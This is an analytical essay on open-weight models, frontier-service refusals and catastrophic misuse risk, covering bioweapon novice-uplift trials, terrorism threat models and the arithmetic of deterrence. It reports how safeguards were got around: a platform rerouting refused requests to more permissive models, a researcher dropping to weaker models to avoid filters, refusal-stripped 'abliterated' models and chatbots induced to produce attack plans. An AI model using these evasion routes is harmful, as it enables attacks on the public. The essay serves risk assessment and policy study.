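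After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works, at great expense. He also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit.

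Black October doesn't settle the question. Disclosures rise when defenders find more flaws, which was partly the purpose of the restricted early access to Mythos. The number of break-ins would be better evidence, especially if investigators could identify the model the attackers used.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

If open models weaken restrictions on frontier services, one response is to restrict open models too. The US government was considering this in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the options included sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models by distillation.

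Technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Microsoft says that more than 270 companies and organisations signed it. The signatories concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams can find and fix flaws that one company would miss. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

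Many of the signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and Featherless sells access to the models. But OpenAI and Google, which earn money from closed models, also signed, as did the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that forbidding American companies to use them would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

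Amodei also proposes that governments keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. The first two measures would slow the developers of the best open models, so anyone refused by a frontier service would wait longer for a comparable open model. Testing could stop a dangerous open model from being released at all. Amodei admits that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese rivals.

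Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the press coverage suggested, including that a general ban is the wrong remedy. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories draw their examples from software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. Amodei worries most about biology, where he fears that an attacker could work quickly with widely available materials while a defence took years.

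## Does the group that restrictions deter matter for catastrophic risk?

Restrictions on frontier services probably stop more low-skill opportunists than anyone else, at least on hard tasks. This lowers catastrophic risk only if some of those people could have caused mass casualties or shut down essential services. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger from terrorism into three parts:

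expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Opportunists could matter because their large numbers lead to more attempts. Trained groups make fewer attempts but succeed more often and can do more damage. Kempkey and colleagues think AI help with planning will probably increase both attempts and successes. They are less sure that it will make attacks deadlier, because a better plan doesn't remove the physical obstacles to carrying it out. They judge the direction of each change but not its size, so their work doesn't establish which group matters more.

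### Why beginners might matter

Most people have no training in biology, chemistry or hacking, so even if only a tiny share of them wanted to commit mass murder, they would outnumber the trained groups that do. Threats of retaliation also deter individuals less than they deter governments. A government that released a disease would have to fear other governments' response, and the disease could reach its own people, but someone who expects to die in the attack has less to fear from either.

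*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that few people both know how to cause a catastrophe and want to. People who want to start an epidemic, for example, rarely know any virology. AI could supply the missing knowledge, so if he is right, refusing to help beginners protects against the people whom ignorance used to stop. Many developers share this worry.

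*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far worse with AI. This Japanese cult, whose expertise the paper describes as limited, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper's main concern is disease, because a small release can grow by itself.

Some fighters say that AI already replaces part of their learning through practice. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. They said the group had used the major frontier services since 2023, including to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy."

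These are the fighters' own accounts, and it is hard to check how much the AI contributed. Boko Haram also had commanders, captured weapons and years of combat experience, so its members are very different from a beginner working alone. According to the same article, terrorists' use of AI has not yet led to mass-casualty attacks, but in November 2026 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable attack plans. A beginner would still have to carry out such a plan.

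### Skills that are hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. For example, an experienced laboratory worker can see that a dish of cells is unhealthy but may struggle to explain how they can tell. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) call specialised expertise and tacit knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, citing a 2014 work by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes. They think AI may now be lowering that barrier.

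Weapons programmes need organisation as well as skill. The Soviet state programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. Biopreparat produced weapons on a large scale, so a single attack wouldn't necessarily need as many people. Still, a beginner working alone would have to do the kinds of work that the programme divided among specialists.

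Aum Shinrikyo supports the argument that beginners are unlikely to cause a catastrophe better than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The cult's $69 million nerve-agent programme belongs in Zhang's highest funding tier, and its members included university-trained scientists. Its attempts to make biological weapons caused no known deaths. Its subway attack killed 13 people after years of work, although the cult had far more money and skill than any opportunist has.

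AI might have helped the cult a great deal if the cult mainly lacked knowledge, but much less if its problems were poor management, secrecy and handling dangerous materials. The attack is therefore good evidence that a determined group outside government can make a chemical weapon, but weak evidence about what a beginner with a chatbot could do.

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others in the United States, are the closest case to a successful attack by an individual. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the perpetrator had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store the spores. A chatbot's refusal would have done little to stop this skilled lone operator, who already had the knowledge and the laboratory.

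People can also pass on tacit knowledge without AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. People linked to the cartels reportedly joined a foreign legion in Ukraine to train with drones, though the attacks had started rising earlier. They write that human skill, not AI knowledge, has moved out of war zones so far. A criminal group can send members for training or hire someone who already has the skill, but an isolated beginner usually can't do either.

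Most terrorists don't try anything so difficult. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to a study by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian summarised in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Testing something new takes time and money, and exposes a group to surveillance and informers. The study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* similarly argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable tools and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical.

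This history is a good guide to typical attacks but a weaker guide to catastrophes, which come from rare exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, didn't behave like most terrorist groups. AI could also weaken the preference for simple methods, since people often choose them because the alternatives are difficult.

### Two trials with beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI gives beginners the skills they lack. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI blocked.

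Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods, so they had to work out how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people perform worse. The result also doesn't rule out a real benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

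The partial results favour AI slightly. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. They did this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

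One result also weakens the tacit knowledge argument. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be hard, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video may teach some skills that written instructions can't.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, and found a much larger benefit from AI. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each usually did one longer task, either with AI or without.

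AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio. The threat-actor taxonomy, by a different Zhang, cites it as a fourfold gain. On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 28% and experts using only the internet scored 22%, but the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favours the beginners.

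| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 57 |
| Setting | Working laboratory | Computer |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Measure | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Safeguards | Filters off | On, but 89.6% reported no difficulty with them |

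### Why the results differ

A beginner can copy a model's answer into a written test without understanding it. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the best model working alone often scored higher than a beginner using AI, which suggests that the beginner sometimes made the answer worse. Copying an answer isn't enough for a laboratory task, which also takes steady hands and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

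Beginners also have trouble recognising bad advice. In one laboratory task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and chemicals, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about as often. An expert would probably have caught some of the models' mistakes.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI helped on every set of written tasks except one, for which everyone received the scientific paper the tasks were based on. On that set, the group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%. Much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding and condensing published knowledge. If so, AI helps most when a beginner doesn't know what to read, and a weapon-maker has other problems too.

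Neither trial reproduced the whole problem. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one project. These choices made success easier than it would be in reality, with or without AI. But more practice with AI might have helped, since the participants had only four hours of AI training.

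Both trials also used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so anyone can probably now download one that is better overall than the models in either trial. It may not be better at biology, though, if its developer filtered the training data.

More recent judgements come from developers and concern skilled users. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. In February 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang reports in the taxonomy. Neither statement covers how much more a beginner could now do in a laboratory.

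Zhang and colleagues also question refusals, because a determined person who is refused knows to look for another route, while a plausible wrong answer might waste their time and leave them satisfied. But a service that deliberately misled suspicious users would also mislead wrongly suspected students and researchers.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that they meant any harm.

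In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and later added other, more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

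This is close to substitution, but a software developer made the switch for the scientists, who didn't need to know which model they were using. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the permissive models were open.

Restrictions had more effect on a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that Claude mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and planning. The restrictions therefore reduced the help a trained scientist received without making them give up. Some open models were probably better than Sonnet 4 by then, at least in general ability, but the researcher seems to have kept using Claude.

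Claude gave more help to a customer of another reseller. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on pox viruses, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these researchers were working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

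None of the five cases involved a beginner, but this is weak evidence that skilled people are the main concern. Anthropic chose notable cases, which would leave out a beginner whom the filters stopped at the first question. Anthropic also says that openly stating a harmful purpose is often a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. Such people are easier to catch, so the absence of beginners may mean that the filters work, or that few beginners tried.

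The scientists also had materials and facilities that beginners lack. The flu researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus, and the pox application described access to high-containment laboratories. AI saved them time on planning and writing, but a beginner with no laboratory couldn't put that help to use. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

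### What the Belfer Center expects of the first attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, who has also written about the risks of open-weight models, and three colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper examines how AI might contribute to a major terrorist attack for the first time, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

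In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he expects a catastrophic attack to involve either an open model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer that uses every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about hacking.

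If Casper is right, strict safeguards at a few companies will mainly determine which model the attacker uses. The prediction is fairly safe, because it excludes only well-protected closed models, which an attacker has an obvious reason to avoid. It doesn't specify how skilled the attacker will be, since either an opportunist or a trained group could download an altered model.

The answer also depends on the definition of a major attack. Casper and his colleagues count anything that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attacker can reach the casualty threshold with a vehicle or guns and little skill. Breaking Defense (2026) published an opinion article arguing that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. At this low threshold, opportunists clearly matter, but AI may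 add little, since people already carry out such attacks without it.

Open models would give the group that restrictions deter whatever advice the models can produce. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with requests that someone planning an attack might make. Every abliterated model, meaning one modified to remove its refusals, failed. One small Meta model scored 97 out of 100 for safety before this change and about 3 after it. The test did not measure whether anyone could act on the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models.

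### Hacking

The hands-on barrier is much weaker in hacking, where the model can do the work itself, as Claude did for the man in Addis Ababa. Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but most of the people in its cases already knew something about hacking.

Most of this harm comes from many small attacks. A thousand break-ins that cost $1 million each add up to $1 billion, the Belfer threshold, though none would count as a catastrophe on its own. Shutting down a power grid or a hospital network for weeks is much harder, because the attacker has to reach particular equipment, know how it works and keep the defenders from restoring it.

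Opportunists who attack at random may still reach essential systems by accident. After breaking into an energy company, data thieves linked to ShinyHunters claimed they could control how much current its car chargers drew in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't say whether they could have. Casper thinks models at the level of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may already be strong enough for many AI agents to carry out large attacks on important infrastructure at once. If he is right, beginners' lack of skill may stop mattering in hacking well before it does in biology.

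### Comparing the groups

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 low-skill people might attempt a mass-casualty attack, and 20 trained groups might too.

| | Low-skill people | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 20 |
| Share that tries each year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Attempts a year | 100 | 2 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.001 | 0.02 |

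The low-skill people make 50 times as many attempts as the trained groups but succeed once in a thousand years on average. The trained groups succeed once in 50 years, so they account for about 95% of the risk.

Now suppose AI makes the low-skill people more likely to succeed and doesn't help the trained groups.

| AI multiplies low-skill success by | Low-skill attacks a year | Trained-group attacks a year |
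|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

At 10, the trained groups still cause twice as many attacks as the low-skill people. At 20, both groups cause the same number. At 100, the low-skill people cause five times as many as the trained groups, even though 999 in every 1,000 of their attempts still fail.

AI would also help trained groups. If it doubled their success rate, the low-skill multiplier would have to reach 40 for low-skill actors to match them, or 400 if the trained groups' attacks also killed ten times as many people on average. AI could also encourage more beginners to try, and five times as many attempts at four times the success rate would have the same effect as a multiplier of 20.

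The assumed baseline success rate matters just as much. If 1 in 10,000 low-skill attempts succeeded without AI, instead of 1 in 100,000, a multiplier of 2 would be enough to match the trained groups. No one knows the real rate, and for biological weapons it may be far lower than either figure.

The group that causes most of the risk isn't necessarily the one where restrictions prevent most of it. Suppose a frontier service multiplies low-skill success by 10 and an open model multiplies it by only 2, because beginners can't correct the weaker model's mistakes. For trained groups the multipliers are 1.5 and 1.4. If the frontier service refuses everyone and they all switch to the open model, the totals change like this:

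| | With the frontier service | With the open model | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill people | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Trained groups | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

When everyone has the frontier service, trained groups cause three-quarters of the attacks, but low-skill people would have caused four-fifths of the attacks that the restriction prevents. Refusing low-skill people can therefore be worthwhile even when they are the smaller danger. The benefit disappears if the open model helps them as much as the frontier service does.

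### What would fix the multiplier

Real attacks are too rare for anyone to measure the multiplier by counting them. A trial also could not directly measure a success rate of 1 in 100,000. If every attempt in a trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes.

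Researchers can instead measure individual tasks and combine the results. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 per task is far below 20, but gains could multiply across tasks. If a project required nine independent tasks and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, finishing the project would be about 23 times as likely (1.42⁹). At 2.62, the top of their range, four tasks would be enough to exceed 20.

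Their own data give little support for this compounding. In their model, AI made success on the three core tasks together an estimated 1.32 times as likely, no more than for a single typical task. One explanation is that the tasks aren't independent, because the same few capable people tend to succeed at all of them. But the range for that estimate is wide, from 0.69 to 2.35, so a larger trial might find some compounding.

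A better trial would repeat the laboratory work with late-2026 models and compare internet only, an open model without safeguards, and an unrestricted frontier model. The difference between the last two would show how much help a beginner loses by switching to an open model after a refusal. The trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%, many more than Hong and colleagues had. It should also include trained scientists, because the comparison depends on how much more AI helps beginners than it helps scientists.

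Evidence from failed plots would also help. If police and intelligence files showed that most beginners gave up because they didn't know what to do, a multiplier of 100 would be easier to believe. If most had instructions but couldn't get materials or make anything work, even a much better model would add little, unless AI could also replace the hands-on work. Hong and colleagues note that their trial didn't test AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. A beginner who could order experiments from an automated laboratory would avoid much of the difficulty their participants had.
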